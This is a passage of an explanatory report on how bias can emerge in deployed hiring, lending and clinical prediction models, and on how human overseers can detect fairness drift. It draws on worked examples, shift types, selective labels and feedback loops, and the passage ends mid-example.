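# Human Oversight of Bias That Develops After an AI System Is Deployed

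## What it means for a fair system to become biased in use

Employers use AI systems to screen job applications, and lenders use them to score credit applicants. These systems learn from past records which applicants went on to do well, predict how new applicants will do, and recommend whom to accept. Organisations often test them for bias before deployment, usually by checking whether they treat protected groups differently. A protected group is made up of people who share a trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination.

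A good test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards, the applicants may change, or the organisation may retrain the system on data shaped by its own decisions. A tool that treated two groups alike in January may favour one of them by December. Many organisations count on people to catch this, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-risk uses. Johann Laux, who leads a research project on the law of oversight, explained on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast that human oversight means people watch an automated system while it is in use and step in when it goes wrong, sometimes as "the last line of defense".

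When a system's makers test it and find it fair, "fair" always means fair by some stated measure, on some sample of people, for some population. Whether trained people can keep the system fair depends largely on what "fair" meant in that test.

### Fair by which measure

An employer might use a screening tool that handles 1,000 applicants a month, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. At launch, the tool selects 30% of each group, or 240 people from group A and 60 from group B.

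A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision. The selection-rate gap is one group's rate minus the other's, and the selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher. At launch, the gap is zero and the ratio is 1. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) lists equal selection rates, or "statistical parity", among the definitions that research on algorithmic fairness began with.

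Some months later, the tool still selects 30% of group A but only 24% of group B. The gap is now six percentage points, and the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.80.

That number matters because of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of their guidelines on employee selection. Under the guidelines, as published in the federal code (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of exactly 0.80 is not below that threshold, so an employer who checks nothing else finds nothing to report. (Selecting 47 people from group B instead of 48 would bring the ratio down to 0.78.) Yet each month 12 people lose a place that the tool would have given them at launch, or 144 over a year. Under the guidelines,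 a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

The rule's future is in doubt. A US Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), calls the guidelines unconstitutional because they base liability on unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent. A proposal to rescind them then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that a final rule was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The ratio remains a convenient calculation whether or not the guidelines are rescinded.

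Selection rates also leave out how many of the applicants could do the job, which two other measures take into account. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* defines equal opportunity as identical sensitivity across protected groups. In hiring, sensitivity is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects, and the difference between two groups' shares is the equal-opportunity gap. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual outcome rates. If the tool gives a batch of applicants an 80% chance of doing the job well, about 80% of them should do it well. Calibration within groups means that this holds separately for group A and group B.

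Suppose half of the applicants in each group are qualified at launch, and the tool correctly predicts that five in six of the people it selects are qualified. The later fall to 24% could have at least two quite different explanations.

| | Group A | Group B at launch | Group B later, if 100 are still qualified | Group B later, if only 80 are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
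| Qualified | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Selected | 240 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Qualified and selected | 200 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Share of the qualified who are selected | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of the selected who are qualified | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

If group B still has 100 qualified applicants, the tool now rejects ten qualified people a month whom it would once have selected, and an equal-opportunity gap of ten points has opened. If the number of qualified applicants has dropped to 80, the tool selects half of them, just as it does in group A. Its predictions are then as good as before, and only the selection rates differ between the groups. The employer sees 48 selections in both cases and can't tell from its records which case it faces, because it seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done. The distinction could also matter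 in court, because in the Office of Legal Counsel's view a plaintiff must show that the hiring practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.

The table also shows why the measures can conflict. In any group, the share of applicants who are both qualified and selected equals the selection rate times the share of selected applicants who are qualified. It also equals the share of applicants who are qualified times the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects. So if two groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified, they can't match on all three of the other rates.

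If the employer insists on going back to a 30% selection rate for group B, which has 80 qualified applicants, it must now select 60 people. For five in six of them to be qualified, as in group A, the tool has to select 50 of the 80 qualified applicants, or 62.5%, compared with 50% in group A. If it selects only half of the 80, then 40 of the 60 people selected are qualified, or 67%, compared with 83% in group A. Equal selection rates therefore make the groups differ on at least one of the other two measures.

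Calculation alone cannot determine which fairness measure should take priority when they conflict. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls choosing a measure a policy choice because the trade-offs differ between uses. Many developers have not made that choice. The same article cites an audit of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any fairness measure.

### Fair on which sample, and for whom

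Even a well-chosen measure is calculated from a limited number of people. If the employer's launch test covered 200 applicants from group B and the tool selected 30% of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 36%, using the usual 95% margin of error. Such a test could hardly distinguish a fair tool from one that already had the later problem. Ferrara criticises comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths, because this produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

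Ferrara notes that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel and the final rates come out equal. Such a tool would pass a launch test on selection rates, but a modest change in who applies could then make those rates unequal.

Bias is different from chance. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe bias as a systematic distortion, whereas random error averages out over time. In the running example, 30% and 24% are the tool's true rates for group B at launch and later. Real overseers don't know the true rates and must estimate them from noisy monthly counts.

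The population a system is used on can also change. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) followed a model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center used to predict suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. They tracked how many flagged patients staff would need to screen to find one true case. The median was 19 in the model's first year, but the number jumped in February 2021 and the median from then on was 136. The medical centre had begun to apply the model to a much broader set of patients. Among the kind of patients it had served before, the figure stayed at about 22, so the model had not got worse at its original task. This example shows a loss of overall usefulness and doesn't measure gaps between protected groups, but a fairness test has the same limitation, because its result holds only for people like those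 in the test.

### Bias that arises after launch

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum named this problem emergent bias and distinguished it by origin from preexisting and technical bias. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions, and enters a system through the people who build it or the material they build it from. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machinery or from the way designers represent human matters in a form a computer can handle. Emergent bias appears only in use, typically some time after the design is finished, when knowledge, the population or cultural values have changed, or when the system's users differ from those its designers had in mind. More recently, Schwartz and colleagues expressed the same idea, writing that people can introduce bias into an AI system on purpose or by accident, or it can "emerge as the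 AI is used in an application".

The origin of a bias matters to the people overseeing a system because it determines whether a test before launch could find it. If a hiring model learns from twenty years of records in which managers preferred men, the bias is in the data from the first day, and a good enough test before launch could find it. No test before launch can find a bias whose cause hasn't happened yet, so someone also has to check for bias after the system is in use.

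Fairness drift is a newer term, from research on clinical prediction models. Davis, Walsh and Matheny define it as "differential performance drift across subpopulations", meaning that a model's performance changes over time, and changes more for some groups than for others. When the term is applied to hiring and credit as well, it means any change over time in how differently a deployed system treats or serves two groups. Emergent bias describes where an unfairness came from, while fairness drift is a change an overseer can measure, whether the gap between groups widens or narrows. A system that was biased from the start can therefore drift too, becoming more or less biased.

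In the largest demonstration, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They trained three models on cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They left one version of each model unchanged and checked it every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

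Whether these models were fair at the outset depends on the measure, as in the hiring example. The researchers found no initial difference in calibration by race or sex, so the models would have passed a calibration test. They would have failed a test of equal opportunity, because both missed a larger share of women's cases than men's, by about 14 percentage points for readmission and about 18 for pneumonia. The small number of women makes both estimates rough.

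Over the following ten years, the gap in accuracy (the share of all patients whom a model classified correctly) between women and men widened in all three models. In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap between the sexes shrank because calibration got worse for men while holding steady for women. That model also lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but lost more for Black patients. The readmission model's overall performance declined, but its racial gaps stayed about the same. A decline in overall performance is therefore a poor guide to whether fairness has drifted.

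Davis and colleagues conclude that one-time assessments during development cannot assure fairness, and their data support this by showing that fairness gaps can open in a model that stays the same. But the study is exploratory, and the researchers used the models only to score past records, so nobody's treatment depended on them. The study doesn't show how often such gaps open in hiring or lending, or whether a person monitoring the model would have noticed them.

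### Two kinds of overseer

People can watch a system from two positions. A case reviewer sees one application at a time and may accept the system's recommendation or override it by making a different decision. A system monitor looks at aggregate results and may order changes to the system or stop it. Laux similarly distinguishes a human "in the loop", who checks a recommendation before anyone acts on it, from a human "on the loop", who supervises a system that acts by itself.

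In the running example, the drift looks very different to a case reviewer and to a system monitor. If ten case reviewers share the 1,000 monthly applications equally, each handles about 20 from group B. The tool recommended about six of those 20 at launch and now recommends about five. Each reviewer therefore sees roughly one extra rejection a month among 100 files, and that rejection may look reasonable on its own. A system monitor with the monthly totals sees recommendations for group B fall from 60 to 48.

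Reviewers can still be a source of warning. Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that a tool's users may notice it failing before performance monitoring detects any change. This is an observation about clinical practice, offered without measurements. It probably applies best to failures that look odd in a single case, such as an alert for a patient who is plainly well, and less to a small shift in one group's selection rate, which seldom makes any single case look odd.

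Putting someone in either position also doesn't mean that the person can do the work. Laux imagines giving an overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad. An organisation could then formally meet a requirement to instruct overseers, but it would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions had any effect. Laux concedes that such testing is slow and costly.

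The monitor who sees 48 selections can't tell from that total whether group B still has 100 qualified applicants or only 80, so doesn't know whether the tool has begun to pass over people it should have picked. The reviewers have the applications and could judge whether some of the rejected applicants were qualified, but they have little reason to look harder at group B's rejections until someone with the totals asks them to.

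## How changes in applicants make a fixed model biased

A fixed model uses an unchanging rule to turn an applicant's details into a decision, so two people with the same details get the same decision even if one applies in January and the other in December. The results for a group can still change, because they also depend on who applies, what the details indicate, and how many applicants go on to repay a loan or do a job well.

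A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, sorts these shifts by what changes. In a demographic shift, each group's share of the applicants changes. In a covariate shift, the applicants' details change. In a concept shift, the same details come to indicate a different outcome. In a label shift, the overall share of good outcomes changes. In a dependence shift, the link between group and outcome changes, as when repayment falls in one group only. The type matters because each can change some fairness measures and leave others unchanged.

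### A new mix of applicants

The simplest change is in the relative size of the groups. If group B grows from 20% to 40% of a lender's applicants, but the people within each group are similar to those who applied before, each group's approval and repayment rates stay about the same. The gaps between the groups therefore don't widen, but any existing gap that disadvantages group B now affects more people.

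A change in the mix of applicants within one group can do more harm. Suppose a credit model is better at judging people with long credit histories. Among good payers (applicants who would repay), it approves 90% of those with long histories and 50% of those with short ones. At launch, three-quarters of the good payers in both group A and group B have long histories, so the model approves 80% of good payers in each group (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%). The lender then starts advertising to young people in group B, and soon only half of that group's good payers have long histories. The model now approves 70% of good payers in group B, but still 80% in group A. This creates an equal-opportunity gap of ten percentage points, although the model treats each kind of applicant as before. The model was already worse at judging people with short histories at launch, but this affected both groups equally.

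The mix of American mortgage borrowers changed in the 2000s. In *The Vulnerability of Minority Homeowners in the Housing Boom and Bust*, the economists Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2016) linked the mortgages of about 270,000 homeowners in seven metropolitan areas to their credit records. They reasoned that easier credit draws in people who had not yet bought homes, and that these people tend to be at higher risk. Their results fit this. Among people who refinanced, racial and ethnic differences in foreclosure were tiny for those who had bought their homes between 1998 and 2000, but substantial for those who had bought between 2001 and 2007. A lender that tested a model on the earlier buyers would have been using it on quite different ones a few years later.

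### An input that changes its meaning

An applicant's details are only indirect evidence of what an employer or lender wants to know, and that evidence can become more or less reliable. If many of group B's job applicants studied at one college, for example, the college might improve its teaching. Its graduates' CVs would look the same as before, so a hiring tool would select the same share of them, but more of the graduates the tool rejected could now do the job well. A system monitor who watched only selection rates would see no change.

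Something like this happened to credit scores in 2020, when the US government paused payments on federal student loans. Overdue loans went back to being "current" on credit reports, unless they were already in default. In *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), Daniel Mangrum and Crystal Wang of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the median score of borrowers who had been behind on their payments but not in default rose from 501 to 575 in a year. Scores rose because the loans were relabelled, not because borrowers had caught up, so a score of 575 at the end of 2020 meant something different from a score of 575 a year earlier. Missed payments began to appear on credit reports again in early 2025, and Mangrum and Wang expected the scores of more than nine million borrowers to drop substantially.

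A change like this affects two groups unequally if the borrowers concerned are more common in one of them. *Trump’s Student Loan Delinquency Crisis Unmasked*, from the US think tank The Century Foundation, puts the delinquency rate on student loans in 2025 at around 25% overall and nearly 50% among Black and Native American borrowers. The return of the marks therefore probably lowered the scores of a larger share of Black and Native American borrowers than of borrowers overall. Its effect on the fairness of any lender's model is a guess, because neither organisation tested one.

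### A fall in one group's repayment rate

In a recession, one group may lose more jobs than another, so fewer of its members can repay loans. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) analyzed how this affects the fairness of a fixed model in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*.

They assume that within each group, the people who would repay have the same mix of details as before, and so do the people who wouldn't. Only the proportions of the two change. Since the model decides from the details alone, it must approve the same share of group B's good payers as it did at launch, and the same share of its bad payers. The equal-opportunity gap, which compares the share of good payers approved in each group, therefore stays what it was at launch. Equalized odds, a stricter measure that requires both shares to match across groups, doesn't change either.

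Approval rates have no such protection. A group's approval rate is an average over its good and bad payers, and the average shifts when their proportions do. Take a model that approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. If r is the share of a group who would repay, then:

approval rate = 0.80r + 0.20(1 − r) = 0.20 + 0.60r

share of approved borrowers who repay = 0.80r ÷ (0.20 + 0.60r)

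At launch, half of each group would repay. Later the figure for group B falls to 35%, while group A stays as it was.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Either group at launch | Group B later |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 350 |
| Would not repay | 500 | 650 |
| Approved and would repay | 400 | 280 |
| Approved and would not repay | 100 | 130 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 41% |
| Share of good payers who are approved | 80% | 80% |
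| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 80% | 68% |

The equal-opportunity gap is still zero, but the approval rates now differ by nine percentage points. The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio would drop below 0.80 only if Group B's repayment rate fell below one in three.

Calibration also changes, but in group B's favor. If the model gave each approved borrower an 80% chance of repaying, it now overestimates that chance by 12 percentage points for approved borrowers in group B. Someone monitoring approval rates would conclude that the model had become biased against group B, while someone monitoring calibration would conclude that it had become too lenient toward the same group. Correcting the forecasts would give the lender a reason to approve fewer applicants from group B.

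Asiaee and Aryan also prove that approval rates that were equal before this kind of shift become unequal after it, with two exceptions. The rates stay equal if the model is useless, approving good and bad payers at the same rate, or if the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. For the changes to offset each other in the example, group A's repayment rate would also have to fall by 15 points.

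Part of this was known. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, had already stated the condition under which equalized odds hold steady. They also gave one for approval rates, which cannot move if each group's applicants have the same details as before. That is why the hiring tool's selection rates stayed the same when the college improved. Put together, the cases look like this for a fixed model:

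| What changes | What stays the same | Gap in approval rates | Equal-opportunity gap | Gap in the share of approved borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the groups | Everything within each group | Cannot move | Cannot move | Cannot move |
| The applicants' details within a group | How often people with given details repay | Can move | Can move | Can move |
| What the details indicate | The details within each group | Cannot move | Can move | Can move |
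| The repayment rate within a group | The details of its good payers and of its bad payers | Can move | Cannot move | Can move |

The last row also shows how a lender could estimate a change in repayment without waiting for any loan to run its course. If it knows from launch that the model approves 80% of good payers and 20% of bad ones, and group B's approval rate falls to 41%, it can calculate that 35% of the group's applicants would repay. This estimate assumes that the model still approves both kinds of payer at their launch rates. The approval rate would also be 41% if half of group B would still repay but the model now approved only 62% of them, which would be an equal-opportunity gap of 18 points. The lender could tell the two cases apart only later, from the share of approved borrowers who had repaid, which would be 68% in the first case and 76% in the second.

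In Asiaee and Aryan's simulation, the gap in equalized odds stayed near 0.03 while the gap in approval rates grew from about zero to more than 0.2, closely matching their formulas. But because they generated the data so that the assumption held, this confirms little beyond the algebra and doesn't show how often real shifts keep to one row.

Schrouff and colleagues found that real data can change in several ways at once. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from the United States and then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The Colombian patients were older, had different conditions even at the same age and sex, and had different kinds of images, so none of the conditions that keep a fairness measure steady held. These differences came from a change of country,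 not the passage of time, but a recession could easily change applicants in several ways too. It might lower repayment in one group and also leave the people in that group who still repay with higher card balances and more gaps in employment, and then the equal-opportunity gap can change after all.

### Whether the credit example is a case of bias

The credit model shows fairness drift, since a gap in approval rates has opened. People disagree about whether it has also become biased.

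One answer is that the model hasn't become biased. People in group B who would repay still have an 80% chance of approval, the same as those in group A. Group B's approval rate fell because its repayment rate fell. The model now rejects 590 of every 1,000 applicants in group B, and only 70 of those 590 would repay. Raising the approval rate back to 50% would mean approving another 90 of them. If the model can't tell the 70 from the rest, about 79 of the extra 90 borrowers would default, which would hurt them as well as the lender. Mangrum and Wang found that in the years before the pandemic, a newly reported student-loan delinquency lowered a borrower's credit score by 87 to 171 points on average, depending on how high the score had been.

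The opposite answer is based on why repayment fell. In the mortgage data of Bayer and colleagues, hardly any homeowners were seriously behind on their payments in 2005. By 2009, more than one in ten Black and Hispanic homeowners were, compared with one in 25 white homeowners. Some of the difference remained among people with similar credit scores, loans and neighbourhoods. But when the economists took account of how many Black people in each county had jobs, the remaining difference in foreclosures between Black and white borrowers shrank by about half. If group B's repayment fell because its members were the first to lose their jobs, a model that then refuses them credit turns a disadvantage in employment into a disadvantage in borrowing. Good payers in group B are as likely as ever to get a loan, but the group as a whole gets 18% fewer loans.

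*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces this kind of dispute to the question of whether injustice caused the difference between groups. Its example is a bank whose records show women repaying less often than men. The bank has a reason to adjust for the difference if it believes that unjust social structures produced it, but may reasonably leave the figures alone if it finds no sign of that. No fairness measure can settle whether injustice was the cause, and Asiaee and Aryan themselves warn against using a change in outcome rates to dismiss fairness concerns that have other sources.

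Under US lending law, at least as it stood in 2024, the answer was more procedural. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), by Relman Colfax, a law firm that monitored the online lending platform, sets out a test with three steps: whether a model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. A disparity alone is not a violation, but it obliges the lender to look for a less discriminatory model. The firm started looking whenever the ratio of approval rates fell below 0.90, so a ratio of 0.82 would have prompted a search regardless of its cause.

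### Ten years of surgical predictions

The study of US veterans' surgery by Davis and colleagues is still the fullest record of how such gaps change over time. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models left unchanged, but the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed for death and pneumonia.

The models had been more accurate for women from the start, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, so the widening accuracy gap meant that men fell further behind. Two of the models could still miss more of women's cases because complications were rarer among women, and a model can be right about most low-risk patients while missing many of the few who develop complications. Leaving race out of all the models' inputs did not stop the pneumonia model's racial gap in accuracy from widening.

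In all three models, the share of patients without complications whom the model correctly cleared fell for both sexes. A change in the complication rate alone would not have lowered that share, so something else must have changed too. One possible reason is that the recorded details changed. Renal failure, for example, appeared in 11.5% of cases in 2013 and in 14.6% of later ones, which could mean sicker patients, more thorough recording or both. Davis and colleagues did not try to identify the cause.

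The researchers also tested the usual remedy, updating the model. Alongside each unchanged version, they ran a second one and used a program to monitor its calibration across all patients together. When calibration got worse, the program selected a window of recent cases and chose the mildest adjustment that would help. The options ranged from a simple correction of the average risk to a more flexible rescaling of the predictions. Over ten years, the program adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

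The updates did more for overall performance than for fairness, and their effects on fairness varied:

- For readmission, they brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to about its original size. The model's overall accuracy and calibration recovered too, although it then caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start.
- For mortality, they slowed the widening of that gap without reversing it.
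- For pneumonia, they improved accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them. On the accuracy gap between the sexes the paper is inconsistent, since the statistical test found no effect but the discussion describes some improvement.
- Also for pneumonia, they improved calibration more for men than for women, so the updated model had a larger calibration gap in later years than the untouched one.

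Davis and colleagues think the last result probably arose because men accounted for about 1.58 million of the operations and women for about 159,000, so an update fitted to everyone is fitted mostly to men. The larger gap is not clearly a loss, because the gap had narrowed only because the model got worse for men, and the updates reversed that decline. The model without updates would still look better to someone who measured only the gap.

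The researchers tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual (1% instead of 5%). Any single trend therefore deserves some caution, and the mixed pattern is more reliable. The evidence is also from medicine, where the researchers knew what happened to every patient, whatever the model had predicted. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it approved, so it couldn't calculate most of these gaps from its own records.

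### What lenders' and employers' data show

Comparable long-run figures from a real lender are hard to find. The closest equivalent is Relman Colfax's monitoring of Upstart, an online platform that uses AI to assess and price consumer loans. Two advocacy groups had worried that Upstart's use of applicants' education would disadvantage people of colour, and the groups and Upstart agreed to appoint an independent monitor.

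Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares approval rates at different dates. In the first quarter of 2021, Hispanic applicants had a higher approval rate than white applicants. By the first quarter of 2022 their rate was lower, though the ratio of the two rates did not fall below the firm's 0.90 threshold. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 both times. So a gap can reverse within a year at a working lender. The public version of the report leaves out the exact ratios. Upstart also kept updating its model, so the reversal could have come from changes in the applicants, changes in the model or both.

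Other studies of credit cover several years but don't follow a single model over that time. Gies College of Business (2025) describes an analysis of US mortgage data from 2018 to 2023 that found persistent racial and ethnic disparities across banks, credit unions and online lenders. Stancu (2025) used seven years of Romanian mortgage records to compare types of model for gender bias. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracks racial gaps from year to year, but in a simulated recession.

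*Retiring Adult* (2021) reports a result on income that looks more reassuring than the surgical one. It trained a model on US census data from 2014 to predict people's incomes and tested it on each year to 2018. Accuracy fell over time for most of the prediction tasks it tried, but the racial gap in equal opportunity stayed almost constant. This would be expected if the shift had mainly affected how many people earned well, although other combinations of changes could also produce it. The test was also mild because the four years were fairly stable, and the model never screened anyone for a job. When the paper tested models in states other than the ones they were trained on, the effects on both accuracy and fairness were unpredictable.

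Better evidence on lending may already exist but not be public. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, required Upstart to report how its customers and its model's performance changed over time, and to test the model's accuracy for each group. In its final report, Relman Colfax joined Upstart and the advocacy groups in asking regulators and lawmakers to give researchers access to more lending data.

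## How a model's own decisions and its users' feedback make it biased

A fixed model can become biased only when something around it changes. A model retrained on recent records can also become biased through its own decisions, because those decisions determine which records exist. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data later used to retrain or evaluate it.

Some feedback loops do no harm. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a method for simulating long-term fairness, distinguishes balancing loops, which keep a system stable, from reinforcing loops, which push it further and further from where it began. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 27 papers and sorts the loops in automated decisions into five types. Three loops are easy to recognise in lending and hiring: a lender sees repayment only from the people it approved, a hiring platform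 treats recruiters' clicks as evidence of who is suitable, and the people whose judgements train a system may already have picked up its bias.

### A lender that learns only from its own borrowers

Suppose a lender approves the applicants its model scores highly, then retrains the model on who repaid. The lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the new data can't show that rejecting them was a mistake. Outcomes that exist only for the people a system accepted are called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, described the same difficulty with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if a judge releases that person.

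A small group can lose access to credit this way through bad luck alone. For example, a lender might have two groups of customers, each with a true repayment rate of 84%. Each quarter, the lender estimates each group's rate using only that quarter's loans, and it stops lending to a group if its estimate falls below 80%. Group A takes out 1,000 loans a quarter and group B takes out 50.

For lending to continue, at least 40 of group B's 50 borrowers must repay. On average 42 do, but there is about a 17% chance that 39 or fewer will. If that happens, lending to group B stops. Without new loans there are no new repayments, so the estimate stays below 80% and the lender never learns that it is too low. The chance that lending continues through four quarters is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or about 48%, which leaves a 52% chance that group B loses access to credit within a year.

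| Loans to the group each quarter | Chance that the estimate falls below 80% in one quarter | Chance that lending stops within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 52% |
| 200 | 5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.2% |

The lender applies the same rule to both groups, and both are equally good at repaying. Group B is at risk because it is small and because a wrong estimate stops the lender from collecting the data that would correct it. Pooling results from earlier quarters would make later estimates steadier, but it couldn't bring the risk below 17%, because the first quarter has no earlier results to pool.

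A lender that is too generous to a group will almost certainly find out within a year, although one that is too harsh never will. If only 76% of group B's borrowers repaid, the lender's estimate would still reach 80% by chance about 32% of the time, and it would keep lending. But each quarter's loans give a new estimate, and the chance of reaching 80% four quarters in a row is only about 1%.

A lawful credit model wouldn't reject applicants for belonging to a protected group, but it can have a similar effect by using other details about them. If unusually few borrowers with short credit histories repay their loans one year, the retrained model lowers the scores of everyone with a short history. Fewer of them then get loans, so the lender collects less of the repayment data that could correct those scores. This harms group B more if short histories are more common in that group. A lender can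 keep collecting the data by approving a few applicants it would otherwise reject, though this leads to some extra defaults.

Selective labels also hide the harm from people who check for it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal-opportunity gap is always zero if an organisation measures it only on the people it accepted. This is because every qualified person in that data was accepted, whatever their group. For example, the employer's tool selects 48 of group B's 200 monthly applicants, including 40 who are qualified. If the employer checked only those 48, it would find that it had selected all 40 qualified people, and it would see no gap even if it was rejecting another 60 qualified people from group B every month.

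A lender can instead predict how the rejected applicants would have done and use the predictions in place of the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show how this distorts a comparison between groups. The error in a group's estimated share of good payers equals the group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error for its rejected applicants. Suppose 60% of applicants in both groups would repay, and the predictions for rejected applicants are ten percentage points too low in both. If the lender rejects 30% of group A and 60% of group B, it will estimate the share of good payers at 57% in group A and 54% in group B, a three-point gap even though both groups would repay at the same rate.

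Real loan applications suggest that the problem occurs in practice. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) used 7,414 applications for personal loans from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them and had no repayment record for the rest. People from disadvantaged areas made up 21.7% of the applicants but 19.7% of those who got loans. The researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults for all the applicants, based on patterns in the bank's records, and then tested several credit models. Every model's gap between disadvantaged and other areas appeared smaller among funded applicants alone than it was among all applicants.

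That result depends on the assumption that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as funded applicants with the same details. If the bank's staff rejected people for good reasons that the data didn't record, the true gaps could be different. More generally, Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) that anyone who wants to know whether a new system would improve on the old one has to use data that the old system's decisions produced.

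Repeated retraining can make the error grow. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that retraining settles on a stable model if people react only mildly to the model that judges them. Each round then shrinks the distance to that stable model by at least a fixed factor, so a distance of 8 might become 4, then 2, then 1. But this result assumes that the lender learns every applicant's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption and proves that a single round of retraining can move a model as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if the population never changes.

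Their proof uses an extreme case in which every applicant would repay. A common type makes up 90% of applicants and a rare type makes up the other 10%. The model has a single setting, and turning it up raises the predicted repayment of the rare type and lowers that of the common type. If the model were trained on everyone's outcomes, the best setting would be zero, at which it approves everybody. If the lender starts with any higher setting, it approves only the rare type. These borrowers all repay, so retraining on their outcomes turns the setting up to its maximum. The model then gives the common type the lowest predicted repayment it can, although all of them would repay. Valdrighi and colleagues designed the case to make the failure as large as possible, so it doesn't show how far a real credit model would go wrong.

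### Loans that change the borrowers

A lender's decisions also change the people it will judge next. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score. In the model, borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and applicants who don't get a loan keep the same score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 75%. A lender that needs an 80% chance to break even therefore makes only loans that raise borrowers' scores on average. But suppose that, to be fair, it starts matching group A's approval rate by also approving people in group B with a 60% chance of repaying. If it lends to 100 people in group B with a 90% chance, who gain an average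 of 30 points, and 150 with a 60% chance, who lose an average of 30, the group's average score falls. Fewer of its members may then qualify next time.

Liu and colleagues prove that requiring either equal approval rates or equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Under a mild assumption, a lender that maximises profit never lowers the score, but it may still leave the group with much smaller gains than it could have had. The fairness rules do harm in fewer cases if the lender has been underestimating the group's ability to repay, as it might after repeated selective-labels errors.

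The researchers tested their theory on credit scores from 2003 supplied by FICO, a US credit-scoring company, and the results agreed with it. But they calculated how loans would change scores and did not follow actual borrowers. They also warn that over longer periods, changes in the economy might matter more than the lender's choices.

### Clicks and contacts as training data

A hiring platform can learn much faster than a lender, because recruiters react to its suggestions every day. According to Gulf News, some job sites match candidates to an employer based on the employer's previous searches, the type of candidate it usually wants to know more about, and who did well in the past. A click or a message shows that a recruiter was interested, but not that the candidate could do the job. Recruiters also can't click on candidates the site never showed them.

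*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this cycle in recommender systems generally. The system chooses what users see, their reactions become new training data, and small distortions compound. Suppose a hiring platform shows recruiters 100 equally suitable candidates, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. The recruiters contact 20% of the group A candidates (ten people) and 18% of the group B candidates (nine people). The platform then retrains and gives each group places on the next list in proportion to the contacts that group received.

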